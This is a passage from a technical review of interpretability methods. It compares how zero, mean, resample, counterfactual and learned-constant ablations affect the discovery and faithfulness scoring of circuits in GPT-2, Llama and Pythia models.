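| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
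| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

An index of 0.67 means that two circuits of 20 edges have about 16 in common, while 0.34 means about 10. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index under bootstrap resampling is above 0.8. Only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement meets this threshold, and its circuit seems to consist of a single edge.

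The bootstrap column is hard to interpret because new datasets should vary about as much as bootstrap datasets of the same size, yet their circuits agreed much better. Méloux and colleagues think this is because the mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise, but a difference between the datasets seems at least as likely. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits gave a different output from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from the new datasets. Resampling can't explain the 66%, because the same method without resampling had an error of 65%.

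Méloux and colleagues also varied the replacement activations while keeping EAP-IG and the data fixed. On IOI in GPT-2 small, counterfactual activations and averages returned the same 20 edges. Averages for each token position returned 21 edges, including 18 of those 20. On greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama, counterfactual activations returned 16 edges and averages returned 28. The index between these two circuits is 0.571, or 16/28, so the larger must contain all of the smaller.

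The identical IOI circuits can be consistent with the benchmark, where averages did far worse than counterfactual activations on the same task and model. These circuits have only 20 edges, about 0.06% of those in GPT-2 small and fewer than in the benchmark's smallest circuit. The replacements may produce the same strongest edges but different scores for the many weaker ones. The search methods also differed, since the benchmark used plain EAP with averages.

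Changing how the gradients were averaged sometimes mattered more than changing the replacement. On the same IOI task, the version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations found five edges, only one of which was among the 20 found by the version that interpolates inputs. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on 10% and 11% of prompts. A low error therefore doesn't establish that a particular set of edges is the mechanism.

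Méloux and colleagues added Gaussian noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between them varied most, relative to its average, at about 0.2. They recommend trying a range of amplitudes and reporting which components persist, which is good advice because a single amplitude can't show whether a component matters generally or only at that strength. The amplitudes are absolute values, so comparing them with the customary three standard deviations requires knowing the spread of the model's embeddings. The experiment varied only the strength of the noise, so it doesn't show whether the circuits at any of the nine amplitudes would agree with those from a counterfactual prompt.

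## Published circuits tested again with mean and resample ablation

In the experiments so far, the replacement value affected which components a search returned, but it also affects how well a finished circuit scores. Miller and colleagues varied the test on three circuits published by other researchers, without changing the circuits' components. One circuit's score fell to zero with resampled activations.

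### Keeping the circuit and ablating the rest

In the usual faithfulness test, the researcher runs the clean prompt with everything outside the circuit ablated. For the IOI circuit, the score is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that survives:

recovered = 100 × LD(circuit) / LD(full model)

A score above 100% is also a mismatch, because the circuit then favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. A negative score means that the circuit favors the wrong name.

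Researchers can also test a circuit by running the model on the corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's clean activations. Miller and colleagues point out that this lets clean information pass through connections outside the circuit, because a restored head sends its output to every later component. Running the clean prompt and replacing the activations on every edge outside the circuit prevents this, so it is a stricter test of a circuit made of edges.

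### Rescoring the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. They replaced the heads outside it with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, using about seven sentences per template. They also kept each circuit head only at the token positions where they thought it did its job. Miller and colleagues varied these choices:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
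|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Resample instead of averaging | Lower: p = 0.00001 when ablating heads, not significant when ablating edges |
| Ablate at every token position | Consistently lower |
| Average over more sentences | Steadily higher |
| Use only sentences that name the repeated person first ("John and Mary … John") | Higher than for "Mary and John … John" |
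| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. If Wang and colleagues had used one of these, they would have trusted their circuit much less and might have included different edges.

The result for edges poses the biggest problem for the published circuit. Wang and colleagues described particular connections between heads, but their test kept every connection between the circuit's heads, including those they had not described. Removing the undescribed connections raised the score, so on balance they must have reduced the model's preference for the right answer. A median well over 100% suggests that the description omits something that normally weakens the model's preference for "Mary".

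Resampling and a small reference set probably lower the score for the same reason. An average over n independent sentences differs from the true average by a random error, and if V is the total variance of a head's output,

mean squared error = V/n

Resampling is the case n = 1. With seven sentences, the typical error is 38% as large as under resampling, and with 100 sentences it is 10% as large.

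It is less clear why this error should lower the score. A leftover trace of another name, such as "Gary", may raise that name's logit, but the logit difference compares only "Mary" and "John". One explanation is normalisation, which amplifies whatever remains in a shortened residual stream. Averages get shorter as n grows and the random error shrinks. Traces of other names might also draw the name movers' attention away from "Mary". Freezing the normalisation factor at its clean value would help to separate these two explanations.

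The last change in the table affects only how the score is calculated. Suppose that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which here gives 2.5/2.55, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 1,000%, which average 540%. On real prompts, some percentages reached the tens of thousands. Averaging first therefore seems more sensible, but it hides how unevenly the circuit performs. If the clean logit difference were the same on every prompt, a circuit that recovered 40% on half the prompts and 134% on the rest would also score 87%. Miller and colleagues found an interquartile range of up to 50% for the IOI circuit, which matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

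### What resampling adds

Heimersheim and Janiak, who published the docstring circuit in 2023, tested it by resampling whole heads and ignoring token positions. The correct argument name had the highest logit 58% of the time with the circuit, compared with 56% for the full model.

When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. So Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted the circuit more or less than they did, depending on which replacement they used. Keeping the circuit only at its specified token positions also lowered the scores, which suggests that its heads contribute substantially at positions the published description leaves out.

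The effect of the choice of replacement is clearest in the third circuit. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The prompt includes one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and the model must then name the sport of Phil Simms, a football player. The corrupted prompt names an athlete from another sport, such as the baseball player Babe Ruth. The model's answer counts as correct if "football" gets a higher logit than both "baseball" and "basketball".

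Replacing every activation with its mean reduced the model's accuracy to about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling every activation reduced it to 0%, because the model is then effectively running on the Babe Ruth prompt and answers "baseball". The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, because the rest of the model was still processing the Babe Ruth prompt.

Resampling therefore removes the evidence for football and inserts evidence for baseball. In a hypothetical example where contributions to the logits add up, the full model gives the right sport 10 points, 4 from the circuit and 6 from the rest of the model.

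| Rest of the model | Football | Baseball | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left intact | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to its average | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Resampled from a baseball player | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The circuit gives the right answer under mean ablation because no evidence favors another one, but under resample ablation the 6 points for baseball outweigh its 4. In this model, a circuit with any share of the evidence gives the right answer under mean ablation, but it needs more than half under resample ablation. A circuit with 40% of the evidence can score 100% accuracy under mean ablation and 0% under resample ablation.

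The percentage of the logit difference recovered is affected too. The difference between football and baseball is 4 with averages and −2 with resampling, compared with 10 in the full model, so the scores are 40% and −20%. The normalised version of faithfulness, which subtracts the fully ablated model's score, corrects this:

with averages: (4 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.4

with resampling: (−2 + 10) / (10 + 10) = 0.4

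*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses this version together with mean ablation. It also measures completeness, which requires that ablating the circuit does about as much damage as ablating the whole model. Normalising fully removes the difference between replacements only when contributions are additive. It can't fix the accuracy metric in the sports task, where the circuit and the fully ablated model both score zero under resampling.

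The same reasoning explains why resampling damaged the IOI circuit less. The corrupted IOI sentences contain unrelated names, so they rarely add direct support for "John", the wrong answer that the metric counts. The docstring task is more like the sports task because its corrupted prompts introduce other argument names that can outscore the right one.

Nanda and colleagues wanted to locate factual recall, not to find every component that contributes to the answer, so a score of 0% doesn't refute their claim. Ablating their circuit destroyed performance under both replacements, which supports the location they proposed.

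### Whether an average is a cheap form of resampling

In an online discussion of these results, a reader asked whether mean ablation has any use except to approximate resampling with less compute. One of the researchers replied that resampling takes no more compute, since the methods differ only in the values they insert, and that an advantage of averages is that they don't bias the model towards one particular wrong output. The reader had in mind a procedure that takes more compute because it repeats the test with many replacement prompts and averages the results.

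Let f(x, y) be the output when the circuit processes prompt x and everything else carries activations y from another prompt. The two procedures calculate

mean ablation: f(x, average of y)

repeated resampling: average of f(x, y)

These are equal if f is linear in y. In the sports example, suppose the replacement athlete is equally likely to play any of the three sports. The logit difference between football and baseball is then 10, −2 or 4, which averages to 4, the same as under mean ablation. But under resampling the model gets the right answer only when the replacement athlete also plays football, so its accuracy is 33%, compared with 100% under mean ablation. Mean ablation can therefore replace resampling in this linear model when the metric is the logit difference, but not when it is accuracy. A real transformer isn't linear, so the average logit differences can differ too.

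The two athletes in each pair in the sports experiment also always play different sports. The pairs therefore test whether the circuit can produce the right answer despite evidence for a wrong one, which is harder than doing so when the second athlete is chosen at random. This test is fair if the claim is that the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on the task, but too strict if the claim is only that the circuit contributes.

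Another argument for mean ablation is that it can force a circuit to include more of the mechanism. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends it on this ground, despite Redwood Research's objections. The paper reports that in early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching, but the resulting circuits were "qualitatively unsatisfying", while mean ablation led to much more complete ones. This makes sense if the averages come from general text, because they then remove information that a prompt and its counterfactual partner share, and the circuit has to supply that information itself.

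Resampling was the easier test in that work but the harder one for Heimersheim and Janiak's docstring circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports docstring circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B that passed with counterfactual activations but had an accuracy of 0.00 under mean ablation, while one for Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. Neither replacement is stricter in general, because the result depends on what the reference prompts have in common, how much of the model the researcher replaces, and which replacement the researcher used to find the circuit.

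### Whether every circuit is correct under some ablation

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines the task. This explains why a circuit for a compiled Tracr program needs an extra edge under zero ablation, but it could also be used to excuse any poor score. If a circuit fails under mean ablation, the researchers who found it could say that it performs the slightly different task defined by resample ablation.

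The idea is meaningless unless the replacement is restricted. If researchers could replace each activation outside the circuit with its own clean value, even a circuit with no components would recover 100%. The replacement has to remove the information that the circuit is supposed to handle, and researchers need to choose it for that reason before they see the score. In the online discussion, the reader argued that a sufficiently clear question has a correct kind of ablation, and the researcher agreed. This framing is better because a circuit can then be a wrong answer to the question.

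Most subgraphs fail once the test is fixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and the circuit did better every time. Removing the circuit's own edges reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%. These results rule out the idea that any subgraph would work, though they don't show that each circuit is the only correct one.

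Many of the differences in the IOI scores also don't come from how the task is defined. Seven reference sentences define the same task as 100 but estimate the average less precisely. The order in which a researcher averages and divides doesn't change the task either. The claim that "the ablation partly determines the task" applies when two replacements preserve different information, as averages over IOI sentences and averages over sentences with unrelated names do. It shouldn't cover sampling error or the effects of a shorter residual stream.

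A practical response is to test the same circuit in several ways and report all the scores. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for fixed sets of attention heads, by removing them and patching in both directions, without assuming that one circuit is best for every replacement. But requiring a circuit to pass every test may be too strict. In *Circuit Condensation*, circuits from the frozen models that still worked under other replacements generally kept most of the graph, so they explained little about which parts matter.

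### Circuit specificity under zeros and averages

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test and still reveal little about its task, because the model may need the same components for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this with zero ablation, then repeated their experiments with mean ablation. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge.

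For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the model's components with EAP-IG or RelP and took the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They built one set of circuits from whole attention heads and MLPs, and another from individual MLP neurons. Then they ablated each circuit, leaving the rest of the model intact, and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts per task. Two numbers summarise the damage:

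necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five circuits

The random set matches the circuit in size and mix of component types. This control matters because removing any tenth of a model is likely to do some damage.

| Circuit | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, averages | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, averages |
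|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Circuits of whole components were barely specific to their tasks under either mean or resample ablation. Ablating the addition circuit, for example, could harm another task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. The EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared many MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLPs. Neuron circuits were much more specific but less stable. Only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt were in the task's circuit, compared with 89% of whole components under EAP-IG.

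Zeros destroy constants that many tasks may need, so they could make any circuit look important for every task. If this were the main reason for the low specificity, using averages instead should have widened the gap considerably, but the gap grew by only about a point. The test is weaker than it could be because Li and Subramani averaged activations at each token position over a task's corrupted prompts. ARC questions differ in wording and length, so an average at one position mixes activations from unrelated words and may lose information that all the questions share.

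Across the 180 combinations of model, damaged task and ablated circuit, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for whole components, whichever attribution method chose them. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. This agreement doesn't contradict the results of Miller and colleagues, because Li and Subramani did not test resample ablation and removed only a small circuit from a working model. A faithfulness test removes nearly everything except the circuit, so the replacement values have far more influence.

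The agreement may also depend on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most responsive to grammatical agreement, and compared the performance drops from zero and mean ablation in the same way. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for five models, but 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. In the five models with high correlations, the average activations were so close to zero that the two methods inserted nearly the same value. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero. Since most of the published circuits come from GPT-2, high correlations in newer models do little to support the older results.

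Even in GPT-2, the choice of replacement can matter less than what the experiment measures. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the backup heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under four replacements. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.603 with zeros, 0.753 with averages, 0.691 with resampled activations and 0.699 with Gaussian values matched to each head's mean and spread. Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backup heads because they do little while the name movers are working. A ranking that took the ablation of other heads into account gave an AUC between 0.941 and 0.974 under all four replacements.

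### Circuits that change with the input

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different edges must be different mechanisms. They used a meaningless copying task in which the model has to produce D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. The task stayed the same across five conditions, which differed in how often the prompts' words occur in the models' training text. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, and the fifth mixed the bands. They ran ACDC with resampling on three sets of prompts per condition in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

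The circuits differed both between word-frequency bands and between sets of prompts from the same band. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. In the other models, the same-band average was higher by only 0.013 to 0.032. Word frequency therefore affects the circuits ACDC finds, but most of the variation in the largest model would remain if word frequency were held constant.

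To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others. Edges that handle rare words, for example, should help with rare words much more than with common ones. The table gives both gains under each kind of ablation, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy.

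| Model | Resample: own, others | Zeros: own, others | Averages: own, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122, 0.099 | −0.115, −0.127 | 0.115, 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304, 0.282 | 0.127, 0.127 | 0.401, 0.386 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450, 0.434 | 0.001, 0.002 | 0.361, 0.293 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513, 0.485 | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.427, 0.358 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756, 0.733 | 0.004, 0.003 | 0.141, 0.093 |

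Under resample ablation, the edges helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own. The small advantage on their own condition was statistically significant in all five models. It was not significant under mean ablation and nearly disappeared under zero ablation, so Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that resampling produced it.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. Under zero ablation, the three largest models hardly worked at all, so no advantage could have appeared. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger than under resampling, at 0.048 to 0.069, though it wasn't significant. Only Pythia-160M supports the explanation reasonably well, since its edges gave a real gain under zero ablation and the gain was the same for every condition. When the researchers repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, they compared the ablations directly and found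 no difference that survived correction for multiple tests. They acknowledge that a significant result under one ablation and a non-significant result under another don't show that the two differ.

The main finding doesn't depend on this dispute, because the advantage under resampling was small. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were also enough to recover almost all of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

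The strictness of the edge test made a much bigger difference. The common core's accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99 when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of its components, but fell to between 0.12 and 0.62 when they kept only the selected edges. The undescribed connections therefore evidently help in the copying task. In the IOI re-test, the stricter version raised the score, which again suggests that the undescribed connections in that circuit count against the right answer.

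To check that the method does not find broad transfer everywhere, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two separate mechanisms. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Edges specific to one mechanism gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer of about −6%, while circuits for the same mechanism transferred almost perfectly. The method can therefore distinguish between mechanisms, at least when they differ this much.

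Whole circuits transferred less completely between the frequency bands than the added edges did. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached an accuracy of 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare words. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained many of the edges in the others. ACDC probably removed some edges from the common-word circuits that were needed only for rare words. This is compatible with a single copying mechanism, but a circuit extracted from common words alone would have missed part of it.

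## Optimal ablation, which learns the replacement value

Zero, mean and resample ablation all set the replacement value by a fixed rule, regardless of how much that value harms the model's performance. Li and Janson instead search for the constant that harms performance least, and treat the harm that remains as the component's importance.

### The definition and the case for it

They ask how well the model could have performed on a task without component A. They measure performance by how closely the ablated model's output matches the full model's, so the loss from setting A to a constant a is

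g(a) = mean over prompts x of KL(M(x) ‖ M(x; A ← a))

and the optimal constant is

a* = the a that minimises g(a)

The importance of A is then g(a*).

Li and Janson call a method a total ablation if its replacement value is independent of the prompt. Zero and mean ablation qualify, as does resample ablation if it draws the other prompt at random. Gaussian noise doesn't qualify, because it is added to the original value. A matched counterfactual prompt doesn't either, because it shares most of its words with the original.

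No total ablation can have a lower loss than g(a*). A method that inserts a random value has a loss equal to the average of g over the values it might insert, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. This is the paper's argument for treating optimal ablation as a canonical measure of importance. If another method also removes all information about the prompt but does more damage, the extra damage can't be due to the missing information.

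The proof is sound, but it makes the measure canonical only if one accepts that a component's importance should be defined by the least possible loss without it. That loss measures how easily the model can do without the component, which may differ from how much the model normally relies on it. Li and Janson acknowledge that there may be no rigorous way to prove that one measure of importance is the correct one.

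### Missing information and misleading values

The argument divides the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model into a state that no training text produced.

Suppose a model chooses between two labels using only component A. Without A's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). If a researcher instead inserts A's value from a prompt with the other label, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

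A constructed example shows how the two parts separate. A head writes 0 on 90% of prompts and 10 on the rest, and a later neuron switches on when the value is above 0.5. Take the loss to be the share of prompts on which the neuron is in the wrong state:

| Replacement | Value inserted | Loss | Part due to spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Resample | 0 or 10 | 18% | 8 points |
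| Mean | 1 | 90% | 80 points |

Using the average switches the neuron on for every prompt, although the head never writes 1. Zero is the best constant here only because the head usually writes 0.

The optimal constant is the mean if the loss is squared error and the model's output is linear in the component's value, with a slope independent of that value. In the example with heads A and B, minimising the squared error in D would set A to its average of 0 and keep B at 4 or above, so B would still have no effect. Optimal ablation differs from mean ablation only when later components respond nonlinearly, as the neuron does.

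Even the best constant can mislead the model. Li and Janson note that if a component always conveys strong, exact information, there may be no constant that represents "unknown". The optimal loss then still includes some effect of spoofing.

### Training the constants

No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent. They replace a head's output before the model maps it into the residual stream, so the constant can't point in a direction the head can't write to.

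For single components, they train a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one more for all later positions. For circuits, they use one constant per component at every position. In the compiled X-Proportion model, separate constants could preserve the position information that the attention head needs, while a shared constant would erase it. Two experiments that both use "optimal ablation" can therefore give different results on whether that edge belongs to the circuit.

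### Importance of single components on IOI

Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They made counterfactual prompts by replacing the names with random distinct ones, and "counterfactual mean" is the average over these prompts.

| Replacement | Mean loss per component | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
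|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By the paper's reasoning, spoofing causes about two thirds of the median component's loss under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation. Zero ablation also produces the component ranking least similar to the one from counterfactual ablation.

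Optimal and counterfactual ablation give nearly the same result for the median component, but the mean loss is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation, so a few components must have far larger effects there. One likely reason is that their replacement outputs contain other names. If these make the model predict "Charlie", KL divergence increases sharply, whereas the usual logit difference between Mary and John would not capture the change.

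The comparison is somewhat unfair to averages and resampling. Li and Janson averaged over all the sentence templates, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged within each template. Their resampled activations also often came from a different template, so the value for a verb could replace the value for a name. Li and Janson observe that resampling does much less damage on the greater-than task, where every prompt has the same template. The optimal constants also had to serve all the IOI templates, so their low loss is still impressive. But averaging within each template would probably have narrowed the gap.

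High agreement with counterfactual ablation is also limited evidence that a method is accurate. Li and Janson use this comparison because they consider a well-made counterfactual the best of the earlier methods, but they argue elsewhere that optimal ablation may be more accurate. If so, some disagreement between the two would count in favour of optimal ablation.

### Searching for circuits

ACDC and edge attribution patching can't search with optimal constants directly, because the best constants depend on which edges the circuit contains, and retraining them for every candidate circuit would take too long. Li and Janson therefore developed Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), which learns the circuit and the constants together.

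UGS gives each edge a coefficient α and sends the value αA(x) + (1 − α)a along it, so 1 keeps the edge and 0 ablates it. It also stores a probability θ that the edge belongs to the circuit. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each edge, draw α at random between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ). Otherwise set it to 1 or 0, with 1 more likely when θ is high.
2. Run the model and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every α drawn in between.
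3. Raise θ for edges whose presence lowers the loss by more than a penalty for circuit size, and lower it for the others.
4. Update the constants, using only fully ablated edges.

The random values work for the same reason integrated gradients does, which is that the slope, averaged from 0 to 1, equals the full effect of the edge. UGS applies this to many edges at once, assuming that the partly ablated edges don't interfere with each other much. The factor θ(1 − θ) directs most of the sampling to edges whose place in the circuit is still uncertain.

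UGS found better circuits than ACDC and edge attribution patching under every replacement tested. With counterfactual activations on IOI, it found a circuit of 385 edges with a loss of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar loss was about twice the size.

Li and Janson then used UGS to compare the replacements. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with counterfactual activations, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with resampled activations. On the greater-than task, optimal constants again gave the lowest loss.

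Li and Janson also compared the optimised circuits with hand-found ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-found one had a loss 29% lower on IOI and 42% lower on greater-than. Under the other replacements, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found ones had losses 84% to 85% lower on IOI and 70% to 84% lower on greater-than. Li and Janson infer that the older methods penalise good circuits for spoofing. That may be right, but it assumes that the hand-found circuits are nearly correct, which the re-tests by Miller and colleagues give some reason to doubt. Trained constants might also compensate for flaws in a circuit, which would narrow the gap in loss between good and mediocre circuits.

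### Factual recall without noise

Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a trained constant instead of adding noise. For each component, they trained the constant on 60% of the facts to minimize the damage that remained after restoring the component's clean output, then tested it on the rest. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7% with a constant and to 12.3% with noise. The constant probably lowers it further because noise leaves a trace of the subject's name.

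They measured how much of the lost probability each restored component recovered. The contrast was sharpest for attention at the last token, when they restored five layers at a time:

| Attention at the last token | Constant | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Highest recovery | 42.6% (layers 30–34) | 20.2% |
| Average for windows centred on layers 15–23 | 1.7% | 7.0% |

With a learned constant, the peak is 25 times the middle-layer average, compared with about three times with noise. The effects of single layers were also detectable with a constant, with recoveries above 8% for attention layers 30, 32 and 34. At the subject's tokens, restoring nine attention layers at a time had small effects from layer 0 to 30 with noise, and clear effects at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30 with a constant.

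The MLP results bear on Meng and colleagues' claim that the last subject token is the decisive site. With noise, restoring a window of five MLP layers at all subject tokens recovered up to 33.8% of the lost probability, and restoring it at the last subject token alone recovered up to 19.3%. With a constant in place of noise, the figures were 35.2% and 11.1%, so the last token's share of the effect fell from 57% to 32%. This suggests that earlier tokens in the name matter more than noise-based tracing indicated. Zhang and Nanda had also found a weaker effect at the last subject token when they replaced noise with swapped subjects.

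A trained constant is still an unusual input, because it doesn't correspond to any real word and the model receives the same vector at every token of the name. Training favours values that disturb the model less, but Li and Janson didn't test whether the resulting activations resemble normal ones.

### Objections to a learned constant

A constant chosen to minimise loss might restore the model's performance through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson accept this possibility but think it unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The IOI circuit is a difficult case for their argument, because a circuit that relies on GPT-2 small's backup name movers could have a low loss without describing what usually happens.

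They also tested whether trained constants could make any circuit work, by comparing optimised circuits with random ones of similar size:

| Circuits | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, random | 4.529 | 6.527 | 4.264 | 2.723 |
| IOI, optimised | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Greater-than, random | 1.010 | 2.109 | 1.785 | 0.900 |
| Greater-than, optimised | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

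Random circuits remained far worse, so the constants can't produce the behaviour from unrelated parts. The constants did help random circuits on IOI, however. The optimised circuit's loss was about 6% of the random one's under both optimal and mean ablation, so by that ratio optimal ablation separates good circuits from bad ones no better than mean ablation does. Li and Janson trained the constants for only 200 batches in this test, rather than the usual 10,000, which may be why counterfactual activations gave a slightly lower loss on greater-than. The test also doesn't show whether an optimised circuit produces the behaviour in the same way the model normally does.

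Optimal constants, like averages, preserve information that is the same on every prompt of the task, so a head that always signals "a name comes next" will look unimportant on IOI.

Training the constants also takes time, because each ablated component needs its own optimisation, while computing an average needs only a set of forward passes. Li and Janson report that a UGS search takes one to two hours on one GPU, about as long as ACDC, but they then retrained the constants for every circuit they evaluated.

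Optimal ablation doesn't need a partner prompt. Li and Janson give the example of comparing "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one place, so activations copied by position would come from the wrong words. Reordering two sentences of directions, or misspelling a word so that it splits into more tokens, causes similar trouble. Optimal ablation avoids this problem by using the same constant at every position, which makes it attractive for behaviours that don't fit a template.

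### Whether circuits reproduce a model's errors

A circuit that explains a model should make the same mistakes as the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested agreement on the model's mistakes separately from agreement on its correct answers. For IOI, they generated 100,000 prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 884 wrong by preferring the repeated name. They evaluated each circuit on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 that the model answered correctly. For optimal ablation, they trained one constant per component to minimise KL divergence from the full model.

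With optimal constants, all the IOI circuits agreed with the model on at least 99% of the prompts it got right, slightly more than with averages and clearly more than with resampling. They reproduced far fewer of the model's errors, and the left half of the table gives the percentage for each circuit.

| IOI circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Mean, net | Resample, net | Optimal, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
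| Hand-found | 15.2 | 40.6 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| ACDC | 11.8 | 24.8 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| EAP-IG | 41.7 | 51.4 | 44.0 | 24.3 | 25.2 | 38.1 |
| Edge Pruning | 11.4 | 17.6 | 15.2 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 8.1 |

Resampling seems to do best, but a circuit that often picks the wrong name at random will reproduce some errors by luck. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues matched errors with prompts that the model answered correctly by a similarly narrow margin. The net columns show the percentage of these matched errors that the circuit reproduced, minus the percentage of correctly answered prompts on which it picked the wrong name. This removes most of resampling's advantage. Optimal constants do best for two of the four circuits, including EAP-IG's, which keeps about a fifth of the model's edges, but most errors remain unexplained even there.

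On the docstring task, the small transformer got 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts wrong when choosing among 14 argument names. The first number in each cell is the percentage agreement on prompts the transformer answered correctly, and the second is the percentage of its errors reproduced exactly.

| Docstring circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found | 77.1, 35.8 | 47.2, 38.9 | 81.6, 42.5 |
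| ACDC, 129 edges | 67.7, 53.3 | 71.7, 56.3 | 83.4, 41.5 |
| ACDC, 52 edges | 74.8, 37.2 | 59.0, 42.0 | 78.9, 39.1 |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | 65.6, 69.4 | 66.3, 66.3 | 89.9, 60.0 |

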